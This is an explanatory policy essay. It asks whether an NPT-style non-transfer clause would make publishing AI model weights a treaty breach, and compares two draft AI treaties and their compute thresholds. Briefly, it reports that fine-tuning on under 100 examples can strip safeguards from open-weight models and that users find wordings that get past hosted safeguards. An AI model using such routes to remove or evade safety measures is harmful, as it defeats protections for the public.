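# Publishing AI model weights under non-transfer clauses modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

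## What does the NPT clause say, and what does publishing model weights involve?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an international agreement to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in 1970, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. It now has 191 parties. The treaty allows five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to have nuclear weapons, and under Article I they promise not to transfer those weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". All the others promise not to acquire any.

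People who design treaties for artificial intelligence (AI) often start from nuclear ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Hatz accepts this difference but still finds the comparison worth making, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

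Article I is a natural candidate for that kind of test because many AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with an internet connection can then download them. No nuclear power makes its warheads available in this way. If an AI treaty adopted the wording of Article I but replaced nuclear weapons with powerful AI models, each publication might be a per se breach, meaning that the act alone would be enough, without proof of intent, a particular recipient or harm. Whether it would be depends on how Article I works and what happens when weights go online.

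### The wording of the treaty

Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the official text on the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) website, binds only the nuclear-weapon States. Article IX defines these as the States that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so the list was already fixed when the treaty opened for signature.

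The sentence has two halves. The first forbids each of these States to transfer nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or "control" over them, to any recipient whatsoever, "directly, or indirectly". The ban covers a narrow set of items. During the negotiations, the United States told its allies that "nuclear weapons" meant "bombs and warheads". Shaker (2016), the online edition of a negotiating history first published in 1980 by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker, interprets "any recipient" broadly, to include individual States, groups of States, people and companies. The ban also applies to transfers to another nuclear-weapon State or a United Nations peace-keeping force. The word "indirectly" rules out the use of a go-between, such as a State that has not joined the treaty.

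The treaty does not define "control". Shaker uses the legal scholar Eric Stein's definition, under which a nuclear-weapon State must keep physical custody of its weapons, must not give anyone enough access to take them away, and must keep the final decision to fire them. The treaty does not define "transfer" either, and its members still disagree about what it means. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, under American custody in peacetime. Hood (2025), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot*, points out that the dictionary supports two answers on whether this is lawful. The practice breaks Article I if "transfer" means moving a thing from one place to another, but not if it means handing over possession or control. Hood found that the ordinary meaning of the words, the negotiating record and later practice do not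 settle the question, so an AI treaty that used the same verb would be open to the same dispute.

The assistance limb forbids a nuclear-weapon State "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon State to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. It applies only when the beneficiary is a State outside the group of five. According to Shaker, the drafters meant to leave room for American help to the British weapons programme, so the United States may help Britain design a warhead but may not give it one. It is much less certain what counts as assistance. Shaker observes that almost any international nuclear assistance is potentially useful to a weapons programme, which would include much ordinary civil cooperation.

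Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon State promises not to receive nuclear weapons or control over them "from any transferor whatsoever", not to make them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. The article does not expressly forbid these States to help others make nuclear weapons. In 1967 Egypt, then the United Arab Republic, proposed adding that prohibition. The United States and the Soviet Union, which wrote the draft together, declined, saying that any such help would count as a violation anyway. Shaker nevertheless concluded that this left a dangerous loophole where the State receiving the help had not joined the treaty.

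Two further provisions cover things other than weapons. Article III(2) allows a party to supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon State for peaceful purposes, but only if the material comes under safeguards, the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article IV commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful uses. A finished warhead, a shipment of uranium and a paper on reactor physics therefore fall under different rules. Anyone adapting the treaty to AI has to decide which of these three items a file of weights most resembles.

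### What happens when weights go online

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine what output it gives for an input, according to a 2024 report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce. A modern model consists of layers of small processing units, and each weight is the strength of a connection between two of them. Training sets the weights. An algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes mistakes, so that its performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of weights in today's leading models at hundreds of billions to trillions. They are stored as ordinary files, which a computer can copy exactly.

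Producing the weights is the expensive part. Developers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a training run. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, from the American company OpenAI. Both developers published their models' weights. An Nvidia H100, a specialised AI chip that performs 990 trillion such steps a second, would need about 128 years at full speed to do the arithmetic for DeepSeek-R1, and a thousand would need about seven weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, an expense that anyone who downloads finished weights avoids.

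Open-weight publication means putting the weights online so that anyone can download them, whatever the licence terms. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) use the same test in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They prefer "open-weight" to the more familiar "open source" for most of these models because the developers do not release the training data or pipeline.

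A developer typically publishes weights by uploading the files to a distribution platform such as Hugging Face. The accompanying licence may restrict their use, though NTIA warns that such restrictions can be hard to enforce. The French company Mistral AI instead released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another and no single party controls the exchange. An upload does not by itself give anyone a copy of the weights. GitHub, a platform for sharing software, said in its comments to NTIA that even publicly posted material starts out in obscurity, and that wide availability depends on what people and platforms then do with it.

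Next, somebody downloads the files. That person now has a complete copy and the developer still has the original, whereas a state that hands over a warhead no longer has it. The developer has not chosen this recipient and may never learn who it is. The downloader can post the files on another site or pass them on privately without the developer's help, and if the first platform removes them, existing copies remain in use. Tse and colleagues therefore call release one-directional, meaning that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one.

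To run the model, the downloader needs suitable hardware, either their own or rented from a cloud provider. No data has to go back to the developer, which appeals to hospitals and banks but also means the developer cannot see misuse. For the largest models, the hardware is an obstacle. Tse and colleagues expect the risk of malicious use at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and adapting such models takes substantial computing power and expertise. NTIA adds that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as take-down requests can limit their spread.

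A downloader can also train the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. This takes far less computing power and skill than training a model from scratch, and it lets people adapt a model to a language or profession that the developer neglected. It can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have devised techniques to make open-weight models resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo them. Once one person has done this, they can distribute the altered model to everyone else.

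With a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls. Users reach the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send inputs and receive outputs. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off a customer, correct a fault for everybody at once or withdraw the model. Its control is incomplete, because users find wordings that get past the safeguards and some developers allow fine-tuning through the API. Still, the developer has control by Stein's definition, since it keeps custody, gives nobody the access needed to take the model, and can refuse any particular use. A developer that publishes the weights keeps none of these powers over the published copies.

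Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum and places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available. The paper also reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing its weights in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks.

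### A sample clause for AI

Article I, rewritten for AI models, might read like this:

> Each Party undertakes not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever covered models or control over them, directly or indirectly, and not in any way to assist, encourage or induce any other State to make or acquire them.

The sample clause is an illustration, not taken from any draft treaty. Scher and colleagues reproduce Article I as a precedent for the opening article of their own draft, but replace its promise with a stronger one. The parties to their draft undertake not to develop artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because Scher and colleagues believe even one success anywhere would be a catastrophe. A "covered model" in the sample clause is one that falls under the treaty, usually because its training computation or measured capability exceeds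 a threshold.

The clause keeps Article I's bans on transfer and assistance but drops the distinction between two classes of State. Every party makes the same promise, and the ban on assistance covers help to "any other State", so the clause would not allow an equivalent of the help that the United States may lawfully give to the British weapons programme. The change also removes the loophole that Shaker found, since no party could help an outsider to build a covered model. Adding a duty not to receive transfers would follow the NPT more closely, and a download might then raise a question about the conduct of the downloader's State as well as the publisher's.

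For publication to be a per se breach of the transfer limb, the answer to each of three questions has to be yes.

It is unclear whether publishing model weights counts as a transfer. Handing a disk to one vetted laboratory fits the word, since there is a giver, a receiver and a moment of delivery. A developer that uploads weights for anyone to download names no recipient, keeps its own copy, and delivers nothing until the first download. Yet publication spreads the weights far more widely than any single delivery could, and the clause includes the words "any recipient whatsoever" and "indirectly" to cover unusual routes.

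How the clause applies to publication depends on whether the weights count as the covered model. If they do, the ban on transfer applies, whoever receives them. They might instead count as something closer to a weapon design than to a weapon, since a downloader needs the right hardware to produce a working system from them. Publication would then fall under the ban on assistance, if under either ban, and the question would be whether it had helped another State to make or acquire a model. The act of publishing would not be enough to establish that.

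The clause binds governments, but the publishers in the examples above are companies, so it is unclear whether the State has acted when they publish a model. The NPT's negotiators faced a similar problem when Egypt proposed requiring each nuclear-weapon State to ensure that no company or person under its jurisdiction took part in a forbidden act. The United States replied that its own laws already obliged the government to stay in control of nuclear weapons work. That reply would not apply to a private company that is free to decide when to upload a model.

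## What do draft AI treaties say about releasing weights above and below their thresholds?

Two draft AI treaties are detailed enough to compare with the sample clause. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one in November 2025. In the other, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computation.

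Miotti's draft treaty and MIRI's draft agreement both set their main limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither applies Article I of the NPT to model weights. Miotti's would ban the transfer of any model above the limit, but no article of MIRI's expressly forbids publishing weights.

### An agreement that limits training and chips

In Article I of Scher and colleagues' agreement, each party promises not to "develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence (ASI). It must also stop anyone else from doing so within its jurisdiction, and it may not permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI". Scher and colleagues quote two transfer bans, the NPT's Article I and a protocol that forbids its parties to transfer blinding laser weapons "to any State or non-State entity", but they use neither for AI models.

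Scher and colleagues did apply the non-transfer idea to hardware. Under Article VI, no party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the agreement's technical agency (the Coalition Technical Body) authorises and tracks the sale. Sales between parties are normally allowed, and sales to outsiders normally are not. The draft again cites Article I of the NPT, along with the similar ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the rule covers chips rather than software because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, while most AI chips pass through a few companies. Nvidia designs them, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

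Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the party must report it before it starts, disclose the training code, give the Technical Body supervised access to the data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A developer needs no permission for runs below 10²² FLOP. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training (further training of an existing model, such as fine-tuning). The Technical Body can authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, including medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Scher and colleagues kept the 10²² and 10²⁴ limits in a shorter version for a conference proceedings in July 2026.

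These rules indirectly rule out releasing new models above 10²⁴ FLOP, because they ban making them. For a model between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the controls largely end when training does. The Technical Body can demand copies of the model, including the finished version, and can pause a run that shows worrying capabilities. But no article gives it a say in whether the developer then keeps the weights private, sells access to them or posts them online. Article XIII comes closest, by letting the Technical Body test these models and denying other parties access to a model they did not train "except when granted access by the model owner". That wording protects the owner's secrets but doesn't stop the owner from giving everyone access.

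A government that objected to a release would therefore have to rely on wording that Scher and colleagues wrote for other purposes. Publishing a superintelligent model would surely count as deploying it, but Article I bans deployment only for superintelligence. The ban on activities that advance towards superintelligence ends with "as described in this Agreement", which ties it to the later articles. The definition of "dangerous AI activities" is the most open-ended wording, because the Technical Body may extend its scope over time. That body could presumably add the release of certain weights, unless the United States or China vetoed the decision. Until then, a developer could publish an approved model without breaking any express rule.

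Article VIII(4) of the agreement forbids parties to "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, and lists publishing, teaching, funding and hosting as examples. The Technical Body decides which research to ban, choosing from categories such as better training methods for general-purpose AI, decentralised training and more efficient AI chips. A paper that explained a banned training method would clearly fall under this rule, but a file of weights usually does not reveal how the developer trained the model.

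A release would be harder to classify if the developer published its training code along with the weights, or if the banned discovery were the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which a downloader has to know to run the weights. In both cases the objection would be to the knowledge that came with the release, regardless of the model's power. Article VIII(4) could thus bar the release of a small model with a banned architecture but allow that of a much stronger model that used only approved methods.

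*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a different version of the draft. It opens with a warning that its writers are not well versed in international law. It keeps the same training limits but replaces joint American and Chinese control with a new international agency, which has a council of 15 States. If the agency does not respond to notice of a training run within 30 days, the developer may go ahead. This version does not expressly ban publishing weights either, and it has the same clause on publishing banned research.

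Its research restrictions are wider, however. They cover any improvement to frontier methods that raises "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use", as well as training methods suited to consumer hardware. They would probably cover a better way to fine-tune a downloaded model on a home computer. The narrower November 2025 text restricts training methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing resources needed to build it. It also restricts decentralised methods that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities.

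Scher and colleagues list joint standards with China on open model weights among the steps the United States could take before any agreement exists. These standards would address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also outline a gradual route to the full agreement, with an early stage in which the two countries would notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Publishing weights would presumably count as a deployment, so a developer's government would have to give notice of a large release.

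Parties could also bar outsiders from using AI models through an API, an option that appears in the notes on chips but not in the draft itself. This would achieve little if a model's weights were already online, since outsiders could download the model and run it without the API. A coalition that adopted this option would soon have to consider restricting publication as well.

### A treaty that bans transfer, possession and use

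Miotti's treaty comes much closer to a ban on publication. Its Article II obliges each party to ban the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of civilian and military AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, which starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. This wording dates from 2023, and a revised version followed in September 2025.

The list includes "transfer", but the rest of the sentence has little in common with the NPT. It does not mention "any recipient whatsoever", indirect transfers, control or assistance. Under the NPT, a nuclear-weapon State promises not to transfer warheads, whereas a party to this treaty promises to prohibit transfers, which means passing and enforcing a law that binds private developers. A government that allowed a company to publish a model above the threshold would be in breach for failing to prohibit the release, whether or not the government itself had published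 anything.

The meaning of "transfer" also matters less here than in the sample clause, because the list covers developing, possessing and using a model as well. If a developer persuaded a court that uploading a file is not a transfer, the developer would still have developed and possessed the model, everyone who downloaded it would possess it, and anyone who ran it would be using it. The ban on transfer would matter most for someone who passed on a link or hosted a copy of the files without ever running them, though a host would probably count as possessing its copy.

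The treaty is less clear about releasing weights below the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between the Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold, parties must regulate "development and use". Anyone who develops or uses such a system must show that they are following appropriate rules and safeguards, such as information security requirements, risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits.

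This paragraph omits the word "transfer", which appears in the one before, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that the treaty does not restrict transfers in this range. A developer could not safely rely on that reading, because information security requirements for AI models often exist to keep the weights from being stolen, and a developer cannot keep a file secure while offering it to the public. A country that imposed such a requirement on every model in the range would in effect ban publishing their weights. Since information security is only an example, another country could require an audit and a risk assessment instead, and then allow the release.

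The duty on users is harder to apply to published weights, because the publisher does not know who the users are. Each country would have to make everyone who ran the model, including people who had downloaded it anonymously, show that they were following the rules.

Two other provisions apply to models below the Moratorium Threshold. Article II also bans the development and use of human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous artificial intelligence systems", regardless of how much computation was used to train them. A model well under 10²⁴ FLOP could fall into the last group, although here again the treaty does not mention transfer. Article XI lets countries add stricter rules, based for instance on test scores or dangerous capabilities. A country could therefore ban the publication of smaller models without conflicting with the treaty.

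The MIRI agreement, its website version and Miotti's treaty have no Article I clause for weights, but other proposals may. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions an earlier design, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that countries can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

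### Where actual models fall

Estimating a model's training computation shows whether the thresholds affect it. For most language models, this is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from the operations needed per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

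A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is just under the main limit in both drafts. With 70 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the limit.

Kimi K3, a more recent model, is very probably above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and within a day it led a prominent coding leaderboard. Its training computation depends on more than its size. Very large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should then count only those. But even if Kimi K3 used just 1 per cent of its parameters, or 28 billion, it would cross the limit after about 6 trillion tokens, less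 than half the text in the two examples.

| Model | Training computation | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | New training needs approval; no express rule on publication | Developers and users must follow safeguards; no express ban on transfer |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on new training; no express rule on publishing an existing model | Ban on transfer, possession and use |
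| gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | As for the 70-billion model | As for the 70-billion model |
| Kimi K3 | Very probably above 10²⁴ FLOP | Probably as for the 70-billion model | Probably as for the 70-billion model |

The two drafts count operations differently. Miotti's treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train models with 16-bit or shorter numbers because chips process them faster. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of the operations in such a run. A more sensible reading might be that two 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation. This would halve the totals for the two example models, but both would stay in the same rows of the table. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

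If the sample clause borrowed the 10²⁴ limit, the 8-billion-parameter model would fall outside it and its developer could publish the weights. The clause would probably cover the other three regardless of when they were trained, because a ban on transfer applies to the model itself. The MIRI agreement instead applies its limits to the training run, so an existing model can stay above them indefinitely.

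These classifications would matter a great deal to China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples of capable open-weight models, and all four are Chinese. The Wire China reports that, the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI. Under the MIRI agreement, China could veto changes to the rules, so a later ban on publication would need its consent.

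### Models already online

Any limit set below the level of existing models needs a rule for those models. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because many of these have openly released weights, they consider it "not feasible to prevent people from using them". Their agreement lets people keep and run the models but tries to stop them from making large improvements. It counts any further training of a model older than the agreement as post-training, which is limited to 10²³ FLOP.

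Under that limit, by the same formula, somebody could train the 70-billion model on about 24 billion more tokens before having to report it, and on about 240 billion before reaching the ban. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less training. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the number of examples needed at fewer than 100. At 1,000 tokens each, 100 examples would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the 70-billion model, about 1/240,000 of the amount that triggers a report. So the limit could keep an old model from becoming much more capable through training, but it would not keep anyone from making it more dangerous to the public. This fits an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, but a government worried mainly about biological weapons would need a different measure.

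Enforcement would also be imperfect, because the agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a group could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that rate, it would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks.

The agreement leaves a larger gap for closed models. MIRI reports that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. Once the agreement came into force, nobody could lawfully train another model that large, but no article expressly forbids the owner of an existing one, previously offered only through a hosted service, to publish its weights. A party might argue that the release materially advanced the world towards superintelligence. The argument would be stronger if downloaders could use the model to automate AI research, but the agreement does not provide for this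 case.

Miotti's treaty bans possession of models above 10²⁴ FLOP and makes no exception for older ones, so each party would have to prohibit every copy of them within its territory from the first day. It sets no period for people to delete their files. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. That treaty listed by name dozens of large warships that the naval powers had to scrap, but nobody has a list of the people who have downloaded an open-weight model. The ban would therefore reach distribution platforms and large companies, while many private copies would survive.

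The sample clause falls between the two drafts. Because it does not ban possession, people could keep the copies they had. But a platform that kept offering an old model after the clause took effect would still be supplying new copies, and its government might have to make it stop. If publication counts as a transfer, the clause would also cover the release of a closed model that predates the treaty.

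### Why training thresholds suit publication badly

Both drafts use training computation because a government can check it in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. This reason largely does not apply to decisions about publication, because by then the model exists and people can test it. Article XIII of the agreement provides for such tests, but the Technical Body uses the results only to help revise its thresholds and research rules, not to decide whether a particular model may go online.

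Computation is also a poor guide to danger over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a run of 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. A new 8-billion-parameter model would then roughly match the present 70-billion-parameter model and still be under the limit. After a little more than four years, an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would take less than 10²², and a developer could train and publish the model without asking anyone.

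Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. They propose restricting research for this reason. A treaty that limited publication but not research would need to revise its threshold often.

A published model can also turn out to be more capable than it seemed, because people may discover better ways to use it even though its training computation stays the same. Scher and colleagues give the example of a new prompting method, a way of wording instructions, that makes an old model perform much better on an important test. Miotti's treaty likewise acknowledges that new prompting techniques can reduce the computation needed for dangerous AI. A developer might test a model carefully, find nothing alarming and publish it, and someone might then find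 a dangerous use a year later.

Each party to Miotti's treaty must have a tested plan for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, and the treaty gives withdrawing API access as an example. This works for a hosted model but not for copies that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

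Lowering a threshold would not recall copies of weights that had already been released. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the Technical Body can change a threshold immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Even if they did, the new threshold would apply only to future training, and anyone with a copy of an older model could keep using it. In Miotti's treaty, lowering the Moratorium Threshold would make possessing the older model unlawful, but governments would have as much trouble finding the copies as they would when the treaty first took effect.

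Whether this matters depends on why the parties lower the threshold. If they only want to keep up with better training methods, after two years they would divide 10²⁴ by nine, giving a new limit of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The original 8-billion-parameter model, at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would now be well above the limit, but a developer using the newer methods could build an equally capable model with 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is below it. Miotti's treaty would then ban possession of the old model while allowing developers to make an equivalent one, subject to safeguards, even though the old release would pose no greater danger than the parties had accepted from the start. They could avoid this by judging each model against the threshold in force when its developer trained it.

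The parties might instead lower the threshold because they have learned that models they used to allow are dangerous. They could not undo the releases made under the old limit, and judging models by their training date would exempt the models the new limit was meant to cover. The speed of the revision would therefore matter. Miotti's treaty provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. With a gap that short, a dangerous ability that appeared in a closed model just after one annual review could be available for download before the next. A treaty that slowed down training would presumably lengthen the gap, but it is hard to say by how much.

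A limit on publication therefore needs a larger safety margin than a limit on training. If a training limit is too high, inspectors can halt the next run, and the owner of a closed model can still shut it down. Scher and colleagues set their training limit slightly below the level of strong models in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. For publication, drafters could set an even lower limit, or require tests and a waiting period before release. Both options would delay or prevent the publication of some harmless models, and someone could still find a dangerous use for a model after its release.

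## Is putting weights online a "transfer" to a "recipient"?

Suppose the sample clause forbids parties to transfer a covered model's weights, and a government laboratory trains such a model and posts its weights on a public website. The posting is then an act of the State, so the only dispute left is whether it counts as a transfer to a recipient.

International lawyers would answer this using the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties work. Its general rule of interpretation is Article 31, reproduced in Villiger's *Commentary on the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (2009). Interpreters must read a treaty in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice. Article 32 lets them use the negotiating record to confirm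 a reading, or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

An AI treaty would have its own negotiating record, which would matter more than the NPT's. But copying a phrase as distinctive as "to any recipient whatsoever" would suggest that the drafters wanted its established meaning, and Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. The NPT's history is therefore useful evidence, though weaker here than in a dispute about nuclear weapons.

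### What the publisher gives and what it keeps

Hood compared two dictionary senses of "transfer". A download fits the first, moving a thing from one place to another, because a complete file travels from the government's server to someone's disk. It fits the second, handing over possession or control, less well, because one could object that the government hasn't handed over something it still has.

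A sender can transfer weights while keeping a copy. Computers send files by copying them, so the sender keeps the original whether it posts the weights publicly or emails them secretly to one foreign army. If keeping the original prevented a transfer, the clause would never apply to weights, except in the unusual case of a State that deleted its own model after sending it. Reading a treaty in good faith means not leaving one of its main promises without effect. People also speak of transferring data or technology without implying that the giver has lost anything.

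The NPT's negotiators focused on what the recipient could do. In March 1966 the United States proposed that a State should count as having "control" of nuclear weapons if it could fire them, or had the right to, without an existing nuclear power's agreement. Shaker records that the US delegate stressed ability as well as right. Britain's delegate said that proliferation occurs when a State acquires "its own independent capability" to fire. Both governments were defending nuclear sharing inside NATO, so they had good reason to define control narrowly. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without asking the publisher, which meets even this narrow test. Because ability is enough, a licence forbidding military use would not change this.

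The final treaty left that definition out, and its members still argue over the word. Alberque (2017), in a study of the origins of NATO's nuclear sharing, notes that in April 2015 Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating the NPT and quoted Article I in support. The dispute is about weapons that are moved to another country while their owner keeps control. An AI equivalent would be a State that stored encrypted weights on an ally's computers and kept the key. Publishing weights doesn't raise this problem, because anyone who downloads the file also gets control over it.

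### A recipient nobody has named

The words "transfer to" still require a recipient. The 1965 American and Soviet drafts of the NPT banned transfers to particular kinds of State, and Malta pointed out that neither draft covered individuals or other bodies. The August 1967 text replaced those categories with "any recipient whatsoever". Poland's delegate observed that words such as "any" and "whatsoever" allowed no exception.

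The phrase thus widened the range of possible recipients, but a transfer still needs one, and a file that nobody ever downloaded would have none. Once someone downloads the file, that person is a recipient, because the clause does not require the State to have chosen them or to know their name. The lack of a named recipient is therefore a good defence only until the first download.

A month after the August text appeared, Egypt proposed adding "in any form whatsoever". Its delegate explained that a transfer could be a gift or a sale, permanent or temporary, and might pass on only some attributes of ownership. The United States and the Soviet Union declined because they thought Article I already ruled out proliferation in every form. This helps the case against publication, since the two governments that wrote the clause agreed that the manner of a transfer was irrelevant. But all of Egypt's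 examples involve one party giving something to another, and Shaker's account does not discuss an offer to the general public.

According to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT* (2025), the two superpowers effectively decided the fate of both articles, and they were also the most likely suppliers of nuclear weapons to their allies. They were arguing about transfers of warheads to known partners.

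The word "indirectly" adds nothing when a laboratory lets people download weights from its own server, because the word concerns transfers through an intermediary and here there is none. The American draft of 1965 referred to transfers "indirectly through a military alliance", and the Soviet draft to transfers through third States. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the American disarmament agency, told the Senate that the word was there to stop evasion, for example through a go-between. Switzerland had understood it in much the same way two years earlier.

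If the laboratory publishes the weights through a platform such as Hugging Face, the platform is an intermediary between the State and the downloader. With BitTorrent, early downloaders supply later ones. The State could not avoid the clause by saying that it had dealt only with the platform or the first few users.

### Would an exception for publication defeat the ban?

Suppose State A wants State B to have a covered model. If A sends B the file, it breaks the clause. If A could lawfully post the file publicly for B to download, it could achieve what the clause was meant to prevent, while also making the model available to every other State.

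The argument is strong but not conclusive, because laws sometimes treat publication more leniently than private delivery, as export controls often do. A government might also fear a secret gift to one rival more than a release that its own laboratories could study. The answer therefore depends partly on the treaty's object and purpose. If the aim is to keep the number of States and groups with dangerous models small, an exception for publication would defeat it. The draft on the website If Anyone Builds It supports this reading. It reserves certain AI activities and infrastructure for parties, under international supervision, and outsiders "are denied such access" for everyone's safety. A transfer ban added to that draft could hardly allow a release available to outsiders and parties alike.

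A non-transfer treaty that also promised to share the benefits of AI would be harder to interpret. Lawyers have disagreed about how much weight to give the NPT's different aims. Joyner's *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2012) argued that nuclear-armed States, led by the United States, had given too much weight to non-proliferation and too little to peaceful use and disarmament, which led to mistaken readings of several provisions. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association replied that the book chose its facts selectively, like an advocate's brief. *Misinterpreting the NPT*, a Hudson Institute speech answering Joyner, traced the idea of these three "pillars" to American diplomats of the 1980s rather than to the treaty's original understanding.

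Even if Joyner is right about the balance, that would not make publication lawful under a close copy of the NPT. Article IV protects peaceful nuclear activity only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so the transfer ban takes priority. A publisher would have a much stronger argument under an AI treaty that promised the "fullest possible exchange" without that conformity condition.

A publisher might also argue that States do not give up freedoms by implication, and that the drafters could have named publication if they had wanted to ban it. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that restrictions on the independence of States "cannot therefore be presumed". Mason Willrich, an early American commentator on the NPT whom Shaker quotes, read the treaty's silences the same way. He saw no legal obstacle to a non-nuclear member supplying uranium for the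 weapons programme of a State outside the treaty, although the United States and the Soviet Union insisted that such help would violate it.

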